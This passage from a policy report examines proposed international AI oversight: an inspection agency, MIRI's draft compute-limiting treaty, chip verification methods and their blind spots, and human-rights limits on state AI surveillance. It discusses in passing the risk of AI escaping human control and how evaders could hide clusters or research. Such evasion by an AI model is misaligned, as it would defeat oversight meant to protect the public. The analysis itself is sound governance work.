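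Inspectors were most useful in Iran, where the major powers for a time wanted the same result. In Syria, the OPCW could still establish and publish the facts after a veto because its members could act by majority vote. An AI agency could copy this arrangement. Its public findings might be enough to persuade a company such as Microsoft to act, since it restricted services to Unit 8200 after press reports, but they would do less to change the behaviour of a powerful state.

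### Private companies, dual use and the veto

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington makes a broader case against a single AI agency. He argues that the IAEA deals mainly with states and nuclear plants, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. This difference is real but not decisive, because private companies also own many nuclear plants, and the IAEA inspects those plants under agreements with governments. The OPCW visits commercial chemical factories in a similar way. A government that joined an AI treaty could likewise require companies on its territory to admit inspectors.

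Companies would reasonably worry that inspectors who see how a laboratory trains its best model might pass that knowledge to their own governments. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring body for this purpose, and propose reducing the risk by having national regulators deal with the companies. But a national regulator works for its government, so this arrangement would not help when that government is misusing AI.

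Dual use is a greater difficulty. Fuel for most reactors needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can measure how enriched it is. A data centre that transcribes a bank's helpline calls could transcribe intercepted calls with the same equipment. To notice the change, inspectors would have to see the data or the instructions given to the model. Intelligence agencies would be very unlikely to show these to foreign inspectors, and they would have good reason to refuse, because the data would contain the private messages of the people under surveillance.

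Governments also disagree about what an AI agency should prevent. Nabil points out that China, Russia and the United States all regard the spread of nuclear weapons as harmful, but have no such agreement about AI. He cites a mild 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. India, Russia and three other countries opposed it, and China and seven others abstained. Brundage replies that almost nobody wants AI systems to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so states could start with a few minimum standards. He may be right, but his examples leave out domestic surveillance, which many governments consider a legitimate use of AI.

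Nabil would rather divide the problems among existing UN bodies, and he treats surveillance as a human rights issue. Using existing bodies would avoid a long negotiation over a new agency and draw on people who already know the subject. But these bodies have few technical experts and no right to inspect data centres, so they would need more money and probably new powers.

Inspectors may also have too little time. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could respond if Iran broke the rules. Brundage thinks some important changes to an AI system could take hours or even seconds. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might one day watch for such changes, but nobody knows whether rival governments would accept a machine's findings. Speed matters less for surveillance, because a government needs months or years to build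 an archive like Unit 8200's, and an inspector who arrived late could still expose it.

The veto is the hardest problem. If a new agency had to refer violations to the Security Council, any of the five permanent members could block action against itself or an ally. Trager and colleagues avoid this by relying on members' own trade rules, which need no Council vote. Their method could put strong pressure on a country that imports its chips, but the United States could use its influence over the chip supply to protect an ally. Other countries could act against the United States itself by closing their markets to American AI, at considerable cost to themselves. China could rely on its own chips and large domestic market, and has shown by restricting rare earth exports that it can retaliate.

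## A treaty that limits and verifies computing power

An AI inspectorate needs a rule that its inspectors can check. A ban on "dangerous" models would not be enough, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Most proposals limit compute instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found that they generally use training compute as a first filter. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and the chips that supply it are physical objects from a small number of companies.

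In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, published a full draft treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They list mass surveillance among the lesser dangers that a halt would reduce, but their text contains no rule against it. They accept that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such a treaty yet.

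### Who would run the agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. At first they would be the only two members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either could block any decision. The council would appoint a Director-General to lead a Coalition Technical Body, which would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. In an emergency the Director-General could change a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it.

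The treaty gives the UN almost no role. A state should normally try other measures before using force against a suspected violator, and one of the measures listed is an appeal to the Security Council. According to the commentary, the Executive Council could also take its recommendations to the Security Council and the General Assembly. But UN staff would not carry out inspections, and the UN's other 191 members would have no vote on the rules unless the two founders admitted them to the council. Even states that joined the coalition could only recommend amendments.

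A practical argument for this arrangement is that the two founders have most of the world's AI compute, and two governments may reach an agreement more easily than 193. For other countries, though, the agreement could increase the dependence that the UN panel warns about. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the coalition, and Scher and colleagues present the right to own them as a reason to join. Withholding chips until a country signs raises the same worry about coercion as Trager and colleagues' certificates, although preventing a global catastrophe would be a stronger justification than winning a trade dispute.

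### The limits and the register

The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit for measuring the size of a cluster, meaning a group of chips in one place or working together.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
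| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a registered, monitored facility |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those used for some existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models, because the agreement restricts training.

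Other proposals set very different limits. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at levels from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two later proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The limits vary so widely because researchers don't know how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

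A developer planning a training run in the monitored range would have to show the Technical Body its code, training data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

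Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making the chips. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, since an appendix to the draft allows two years to find the smallest covered clusters.

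### Inspections and the response to a breach

Inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously. If a member suspected an undeclared site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But approval would require consensus on the council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, whereas no single member of the IAEA's board has a veto.

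Penalties face the same difficulty, because neither founder is likely to vote for its own punishment. A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself, after which the council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each founder using its own intelligence agencies to check the other.

As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a serious violation could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These could target countries that never joined. The draft limits such actions to what is necessary and proportionate, bans using them to annex territory or change a regime, and requires members to state publicly what would end them. The council would review each action afterwards, though a founder that had ordered a strike could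 presumably block any finding against itself.

The draft justifies early action under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments claim a right to act sooner against an imminent attack, but a training run is hard to classify as either an actual or an imminent attack. Members would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but this promise would not bind a targeted country that had not joined the treaty.

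A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. This condition is meant to stop a country from building up its industry under the treaty and then withdrawing, but it would also make joining much riskier for any country that doubted the two founders' good faith.

### How long a compute limit lasts

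The compute used in a training run is the product of three numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × effective FLOP per second × seconds

The effective rate is lower than the manufacturer's figure because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A thousand chips with an effective rate of 4×10^14 FLOP per second each would together perform 4×10^17 operations per second, reaching 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Scher and colleagues give 11.7 days for a thousand H100s because they assume that each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, using a faster and less precise number format.

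The limit would weaken as developers found more efficient ways to train. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, close to the tenfold fall every two years mentioned earlier. If *C₀* is the compute that a model needs today and *r* is the yearly improvement, then after *t* years an equally capable model needs:

C = C₀ / r^t

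If training became three times as efficient each year, a run that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 3.7×10^22 after three years, which is far below the ban threshold but still in the monitored range. If it became six times as efficient each year, the run would need only about 4.6×10^21, less than half the level at which monitoring begins. This run, which the treaty bans today, would drop out of monitoring after about 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one.

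The table uses the same effective rate of 4×10^14 to show how long clusters of different sizes would take to train a model of equal ability.

| H100-type chips | Today | After three years, threefold progress | After three years, sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 3 hours | 19 minutes |

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unregistered. Scher and colleagues consider such clusters tolerable because a five-year training run is impractically long, but a 67-day run would be practical. These figures assume that chips do not improve, so training time could fall faster. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

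One response is to keep lowering the limits. Scholefield and colleagues mention proposals to review them yearly or even every couple of months. But each cut brings more companies, universities and hospitals under inspection, and smaller clusters are harder to find. If efficiency kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

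They therefore want to slow the improvement itself by restricting research. Members would ban or closely control work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, better AI chips, and training methods that would escape monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. National agencies would keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

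Limits on research are more feasible than they sound because relatively few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue some research unnoticed. The research limits are also the part of the treaty most likely to conflict with academic freedom, but without them the compute limits would need constant revision.

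### Layers of verification

No single source of evidence could show that a rival government was keeping to these rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that one failure would not ruin the whole system. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips: network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Satellite images and public records would supplement them. The study is a working paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had not been peer-reviewed.

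Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, compared the measures in eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are. The proposals by Baker and colleagues and by a 2025 Oxford group led by Ben Harack both combine inspectors, sealed cameras, devices on and around the chips, satellites and protection for whistleblowers. The disagreement is more about how soon these tools will work than about which ones to use.

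| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and production records | Who made and bought chips | Usable now |
| Power records and satellite images | Likely sites of large data centres | Usable now, weaker for small sites |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a known site | Established in export enforcement |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites or false declarations | Usable now, results uncertain |
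| Network taps and sensors | Whether activity matches a declaration | Needs development |
| Security features in chips | A detailed record of what each chip did | Basic features exist, treaty-grade versions do not |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that power monitoring, trade-data analysis and physical inspection can be deployed now, but that the tools a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still at the research stage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) finds that remote video inspection is fairly well established, but that audits of the computing capacity cloud companies rent out would be new. Governments could try these simpler methods on exported chips before relying on them in a treaty.

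#### Finding the chips

Supply-chain records are most useful for new chips, because so few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But the large data centres that Epoch AI had located and documented held only 15% of the total. An inspector may therefore know who bought a chip without knowing where it is.

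Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. This estimate relies on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the draft's register begins at 16 chips, about 1/600 of the number in the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. To find small clusters, inspectors would depend mainly on sales records, local police and whistleblowers. A government that wanted to hide a project would control the police and might punish the whistleblowers.

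The draft tries to protect informants by cancelling secrecy agreements that would silence them and by requiring members to offer them and their families asylum. These protections would help an engineer who could get abroad more than someone at a closed military site in a country that does not let its experts travel.

#### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have located the chips, they can compare the computation the chips could have performed with what their owner declared, a method close to nuclear material accounting. Suppose a data centre with a thousand chips reports a training run of 6×10^23 FLOP over 29 days. At the rate used above, the chips could have performed 10^24 FLOP in that time. If the power records show that they were busy throughout, the owner has to explain the remaining 4×10^23 FLOP.

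Inspectors also need to know whether the declared run really happened. One method is for the developer to save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data used. Inspectors pick a stretch of the training at random, and a small computer cluster that both sides have examined repeats it. If the result matches the next saved copy, that part of the declaration is probably true. Baker and colleagues note that nobody has built these trusted clusters yet, and that researchers still need better tests to detect code and data meant to mislead the checker.

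Features inside the chip could give a fuller record. A chip could sign a log of its work with a secret key that its owner cannot read, so an inspector could detect any later change to the log. Chips might also count their operations, limit their connections to other chips, or stop working unless they received a new licence. Some current chips have related security features, but these could not withstand a determined government. Scher and colleagues expect robust versions to take two to five years to develop, and older chips would then need to be replaced or fitted with extra equipment.

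Trust is also a problem, and better engineering may not solve it. Most advanced AI chips come from American designers, so Chinese officials would worry about secret functions that favoured the United States, while American officials would worry about any chip that China designed for itself. External devices may be easier for both sides to accept, because the two countries could build and inspect them together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that monitors a cluster's network traffic from outside. The method yields raw evidence of computing activity, but inspectors would still need other tools to decide whether that activity broke a rule.

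If verification fails, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch off the chips while inspectors confirm that they stay off. This method is crude but reliable, and it would work technically today. But it would be very expensive for companies that serve millions of customers from the same machines, so the treaty's cost depends heavily on how quickly the less disruptive tools mature.

### Government data centres and secrets

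Unlike Trager and colleagues' proposal, the draft covers military and intelligence data centres. Military computers can train forbidden models just as commercial ones can, so exempting them would defeat the treaty's purpose. But Scher and colleagues recognise that security agencies may refuse any monitoring, so they propose fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automated checks at sensitive sites.

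This compromise relies most on the technology that is least ready. Until devices can replace inspectors, an agency such as Unit 8200 or the US National Security Agency would have to admit foreign inspectors, switch off its chips or persuade the council to accept weaker evidence. The last option seems most likely for the founders' own agencies. Other members would then have good reason to complain that they faced stricter inspections than the two countries with the most compute.

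Companies have their own secrets to protect. Training code and data can be worth billions of dollars, and a competitor with a copy of a model's weights could run it without paying for its development. The draft would let inspectors examine material under supervision, with each viewing recorded, but would forbid them to take away data or storage devices. Challenge inspectors could pass on only information relevant to the treaty. Baker and colleagues go further and look for methods in which a machine checks the confidential material and inspectors learn only whether it complies.

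One clause weakens these protections by requiring the Technical Body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues include it because neither government would rely on an international body's summary. But if a French company competing with American and Chinese companies sought approval for a monitored run, both governments could see details of its work. Once they exist, automated checks that never collect such details would be safer than a promise to keep them secret.

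The draft treaty lists chip features that would let the Executive Council remotely disable chips when it could not verify compliance. A country could then lose the use of chips it already owns because of a political dispute. The need for consensus would stop the United States or China from acting alone, provided neither had secret access, but it would not protect a third country in a dispute with both.

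### Could the monitor become a surveillance system?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including the central facilities and the tracking of researchers. They suggest shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse, because it might give unrivalled power to whoever built and controlled a superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer. This comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting a definite increase in state power to avoid a danger they consider speculative.

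The risk is clearest in the limits on research. National agencies would identify researchers in sensitive fields, monitor where some of them work and question them about their activities. A government could use the same records to watch scientists who criticised it. To prevent misconduct, the draft lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews by foreign officials, but this would not help a researcher who feared their own government more than those officials.

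The agreement would also give governments a new justification for spying. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's technical means of verification, which the draft defines to include cyber and signals intelligence. The draft requires members to respect international law, but governments disagree about what spying it permits. An agency that already intercepts foreigners' email could describe some of that work as treaty verification.

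Baker and colleagues propose limits that would reduce these dangers. Verification would cover only sites using thousands of chips for months, outside experts would vet the monitoring devices, and several parties would have to approve any enforcement action. The first limit is probably the most valuable, since few private citizens or small organisations operate thousands of chips. MIRI's 16-chip minimum would remove much of that protection. Falling compute requirements would create pressure to lower the minimum further, so the longer a treaty stayed effective, the more intrusive it would tend to become.

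### What compute records reveal about use

Counting compute does not reveal what a finished model is used for, so the dual-use problem described in the previous section remains. Inspectors may still be able to tell training from ordinary use, because training currently needs much faster connections between chips.

By a rough estimate, surveillance needs little compute. For each token it processes, a language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter (a weight used for that token). DeepSeek-R1, the model in Hangzhou's City Brain, activates about 37 billion parameters per token. Processing the 10 billion tokens a day from a million people in the earlier cost example would therefore take about 7.4×10^20 operations a day. At the effective rate used above, 21 chips could do this. Those chips would need almost four years to perform as many operations as one training run at the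 banned level.

A cluster of 21 chips would be just large enough for MIRI's register, but its owner could lawfully use it to run an existing model. A model with a tenth as many active parameters would need only about two chips, too few for inspectors to count. Full compliance with the treaty would not affect the police platforms in China or Unit 8200's archive, although a halt in training would deny such agencies better models in future.

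To learn more, a monitor would have to examine the content of AI workloads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan all prompts, tool use and outputs for signs of forbidden research. In principle, a monitor could use the same software to look for a ministry profiling its critics. But the software would also process the private conversations of everyone else who used the monitored machines, and a government that gained control of it could use it to search for dissent. Scher and colleagues want to stop training early partly to avoid such controls, because they expect checks on how people use a model to be more invasive than checks on how developers make one.

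Compute records could still provide a lead, for example by showing that an interior ministry had acquired 500 AI chips and never explained why. MIRI's Technical Body would have no authority to investigate further once it knew that the ministry was not training a forbidden model. A court or human rights body might be able to investigate if it had access to the register, but the draft keeps that information within the coalition.

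## Human-rights supervision of state surveillance

Human rights law limits what an interior ministry may do with its AI chips, and several UN bodies already examine whether governments obey it. These bodies can look at armies and intelligence agencies, which the UN's AI panel and some of the proposed AI agencies leave out, but they can rarely make a government show them anything.

### Article 17 and its tests

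The main rule is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states. It prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts elected by the member states, monitors the treaty. It explained both terms in its General Comment 16 of 1988. Interference is unlawful if no law permits it or the law does not specify in detail when officials may interfere. It is arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances, even when national law allows it.

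The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) applied these principles to AI in OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021). A government has to pass four tests:

- Legality: a sufficiently precise law must authorise the measure.
- Legitimate aim: the measure must serve a purpose that the Covenant accepts, such as preventing violence.
- Necessity: the measure must be able to achieve that aim, and no less intrusive method may work equally well.
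- Proportionality: the aim must be important enough to justify the harm to privacy.

Some surveillance measures fail a human-rights test however useful they are, and OHCHR gives the example of requiring phone companies to keep everyone's communications data. It also wants governments to consider the combined effect of all their surveillance, so a police force that already has cameras and phone records would find it harder to justify adding a language model.

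Article 17 does not mention necessity or proportionality. The Committee developed those tests through its decisions, and the United States has argued that the treaty forbids only unlawful or arbitrary interference. The two standards may differ little in practice, since an unnecessary intrusion is hard to call reasonable, but the US reading makes surveillance easier for government lawyers to defend.

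The treaty's coverage also has gaps. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it does not bind mainland police. Israel and the United States have ratified it, but Israel denies that it applies in Gaza and the West Bank, and the United States denies that it applies outside American territory. The Committee rejects both positions. If the two governments were right, Article 17 would not protect the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 stored or the foreigners whose messages American agencies collect abroad.

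### Applying the tests to protest organisers

Suppose the police in a city with a million social media users have a language model read every public post and flag people who seem to be organising protests. This may interfere with privacy even though anybody can read the posts. OHCHR interprets the right to privacy as covering information that others can derive about a person, and the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 37 of 2020 warns that monitoring social media to learn who takes part in peaceful assemblies may infringe that right. From all the posts together, the police would learn things that no single writer chose to publish, such as who leads a group that has never published a list of its leaders.

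A general duty to keep order would not pass the legality test. The law would have to state who can authorise the search, what the police may look for and how long they may keep the results. Preventing violence is a legitimate aim, but discouraging protest is not, because the Covenant protects peaceful assembly. If the police only want to manage traffic, they need only a date, a place and a rough crowd size. Organisers often announce these, and a model could estimate them without naming anybody, so the search would fail the necessity test.

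Proportionality is the hardest test for the police to meet, even if the model makes no mistakes. If 200 people in the city organise protests and five of them are planning violence, a perfect system for finding organisers would put 195 peaceful people on a police list to include the five. Greater accuracy would not help, because the system would have correctly identified those 195 as organisers. Real systems would also flag people who had organised nothing. OHCHR adds that an AI assessment should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion, so a flag alone could not justify a search or an arrest.

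A narrower search might pass. If the police had credible evidence that someone planned to burn down a building during a march, a judge could let them search posts about that march for a week. An officer would check each result, and the police would delete everything irrelevant. A monitor could tell the two searches apart only by examining their purpose, authorisation and results.

### What UN procedures can compel

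States that have joined the Covenant are legally required to report to the Human Rights Committee, which questions their officials and publishes recommendations. The Committee cannot punish a state that fails to report. Individuals can complain to the Committee if their state has accepted an additional protocol and they have first tried the national courts.

Other procedures do not depend on the Covenant. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 governments, appoints unpaid independent experts called special rapporteurs, and has had one for privacy since 2015. Rapporteurs can write to any government and publish the letter with any reply, but can visit a country only if its government agrees. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments question each UN member about its whole human rights record roughly every five years.

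| Procedure | China | Israel | United States | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under the Covenant | Hong Kong and Macao only | Yes | Yes | Published recommendations |
| Individual complaints under Article 17 | No | No | No | A finding that the state broke the treaty |
| Special rapporteurs | Yes | Yes | Yes | A published letter or visit report |
| Universal Periodic Review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommendations that the state may reject |

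Complaints have changed the law where governments were willing to act on the Committee's findings. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the Committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated Article 17, and Australia's federal parliament passed a law to override the ban the same year. In *Madhewoo v. Mauritius* (2021), the Committee ruled against an identity card that stored fingerprints because the government had not given enough information about how it would protect them. That reasoning could be useful against AI surveillance because it requires governments to explain their safeguards. But people whom a model has secretly flagged may never know they have grounds to complain.

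The Committee also addressed mass surveillance directly in 2014, when it told the United States to make its surveillance lawful, necessary and proportionate, whatever the nationality or location of the people affected. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records the following year, but Edward Snowden's leaks had already caused a domestic scandal, so the Committee probably had little to do with it. Congress has since renewed Section 702, the law that permits warrantless collection of foreigners' messages.

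Governments can also avoid the reviews. The United States did not attend its scheduled Universal Periodic Review in November 2025. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but took part later that year. After OHCHR published a critical assessment of China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang in 2022, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating it.

### The 2021 call for a moratorium

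In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked governments to ban any AI application that could not comply with human rights law. She also called for a moratorium on selling and using high-risk AI until adequate safeguards existed, and a separate one on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as live face recognition. Her report predates ChatGPT, but it discussed systems that predict crime or flag suspects by analysing social media posts. The city's protest model would probably count as high-risk.

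OHCHR described a case in which a Dutch court banned a government system for violating the right to privacy, a step the UN could not take itself. Authorities had used the system to combine records on employment, housing, benefits and health insurance and look for welfare fraud, mainly in low-income and minority neighbourhoods.

The UN's response to Bachelet was cautious. Within weeks, the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution that welcomed her office's work on privacy and noted its reports "with interest". In September 2022, OHCHR published a report on government spyware, encryption and the monitoring of public spaces, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution calling on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Its wording is close to Bachelet's,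 but it is not binding and excludes military AI. No binding worldwide moratorium had followed by late 2026.

OHCHR told governments to avoid AI systems that could seriously harm human rights but that nobody could properly audit. That advice has become harder to follow. The United Nations panel found in 2026 that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Taken literally, the advice would prevent most governments from using those models for policing or welfare decisions unless they could find an independent auditor.

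### European rules and national security

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. To protect human rights, governments must take measures that are "graduated and differentiated" by the severity and probability of harm (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty does not ban any particular use of AI. It requires governments to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but they can decide that none does.

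By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that some governments are wary of the conference of member states that would then begin work. The conference could not impose penalties, but it could gradually build shared expectations of what the treaty requires.

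The EU's AI Act is more specific. Among other things, it bans social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Before using an exception, police must weigh the harm they hope to prevent against the consequences for everyone's rights, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* explains. This is similar to the proportionality test. According to CDT Europe's *Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), two of the Act's eight bans are aimed directly at law enforcement.

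The city's protest model might fall outside both bans. It analyses text, so the biometric ban does not apply. The other ban covers predictions that a person will commit a crime, if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, and organising a peaceful protest is not a crime. The AI Act will require testing and human supervision for many police systems that it classes as high-risk, but lawyers could argue over whether this one qualifies. Article 17 is vaguer than the Act, but it covers this case better because it applies whatever technology the police use.

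Both European instruments make an exception for national security. Under the treaty, as quoted by SecurityWeek, a government need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and national defence is outside its scope. The national security exception is made on the understanding that such work will still respect human rights law, so Article 17 continues to apply. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, whoever operates them. If an intelligence agency's system is also used for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

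One argument for the exemptions is legal. According to an EU document reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Another reason is secrecy, since a public register that revealed how an agency finds foreign spies would help them avoid detection. Many countries also have special courts or parliamentary committees to oversee intelligence work, and some governments might have refused to sign a treaty that added foreign supervision.

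Critics think the exemptions are far too wide. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to any type of organisation, which would include private contractors. *The AI Act isn't enough*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argues that the EU's founding treaty does not require a complete exclusion and that governments must still act proportionately.

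The EU's highest court has also interpreted the security exception narrowly. According to Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, it ruled in 2020 that the exception covers only purely governmental activity. When a state imposes duties on companies in a field that EU law covers, EU rules apply. This could matter if a government forced a cloud provider to search its customers' messages, but it would help less if an intelligence agency ran an open-weight model on data it already held. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, describes data protection law as a partial safety net, but that law has its own national security exclusion.

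The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep operational details from the public, but it does not justify having no outside inspector. A judge or commissioner with security clearance can check an agency's work without publishing it, as already happens in some countries. The exemptions cover the agencies most likely to hold large collections of private messages.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

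New UN rules could also make surveillance worse. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, began as a Russian initiative. It would require its members to criminalise offences such as hacking and online fraud, give their police powers to collect electronic evidence, and help one another obtain it.

Critics object mainly to the treaty's breadth. Members would have to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even if it has nothing to do with hacking. A government that punishes insulting the president with five years in prison could ask another for a critic's emails. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned during the negotiations that treating any crime committed with a computer as cybercrime would "encourage an expansive interpretation". *The final call*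 (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) says that many of the countries involved mainly wanted wide scope to collect data.

Supporters reply that a fraud gang can move its money and servers within hours, while police may wait months or years for evidence from another country, as The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) argues. Indonesia lost more than $500 million to online fraud and illegal gambling in 2025. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) adds that the new powers come with supervision, clear limits and access to remedies. A country may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions.

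The safeguards have some political support. Iran called votes on removing human rights protections from the text and lost all of them. OHCHR fully supported a clause preventing governments from using the convention to justify suppressing human rights, although it wanted the text to name the Covenant. But the convention largely leaves the details of supervision to national law, so the safeguards will be weakest where courts are not independent. The safeguards also cannot stop two repressive governments from helping each other.

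The convention has not yet taken effect. By early December 2026, 96 parties had signed it, but only three of the required 40 had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States had not signed. The three that ratified it, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, have all opted out of the clause that could bring disputes before the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, which are among the crimes the convention's supporters mention most.

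Governments are already discussing an additional protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants to criminalise using AI to spread false information intentionally. Russia's draft covers extremism and "historical content" and would extend electronic surveillance and online undercover operations. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before they agree to new offences. Governments have also failed to agree on how far civil society groups may take part in the meetings that will oversee the convention.

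The fear that a UN treaty can widen surveillance is therefore reasonable, but the evidence so far comes from the treaty's text and the proposals, not from documented use. The convention needs 60 member states before they can consider adopting a protocol, which gives opponents time to organise. A new AI monitor could pose a similar risk if it let governments exchange information about individuals. Its mandate should limit it to collecting evidence about what governments do and forbid it from passing personal data to other states.

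### What a monitor of state AI use would need

Kirchschläger's proposed agency would have access to all places and data at all times, which few governments would accept. A specialised monitor could do useful work with access limited to procurement records, system logs and people inside the surveillance agencies.

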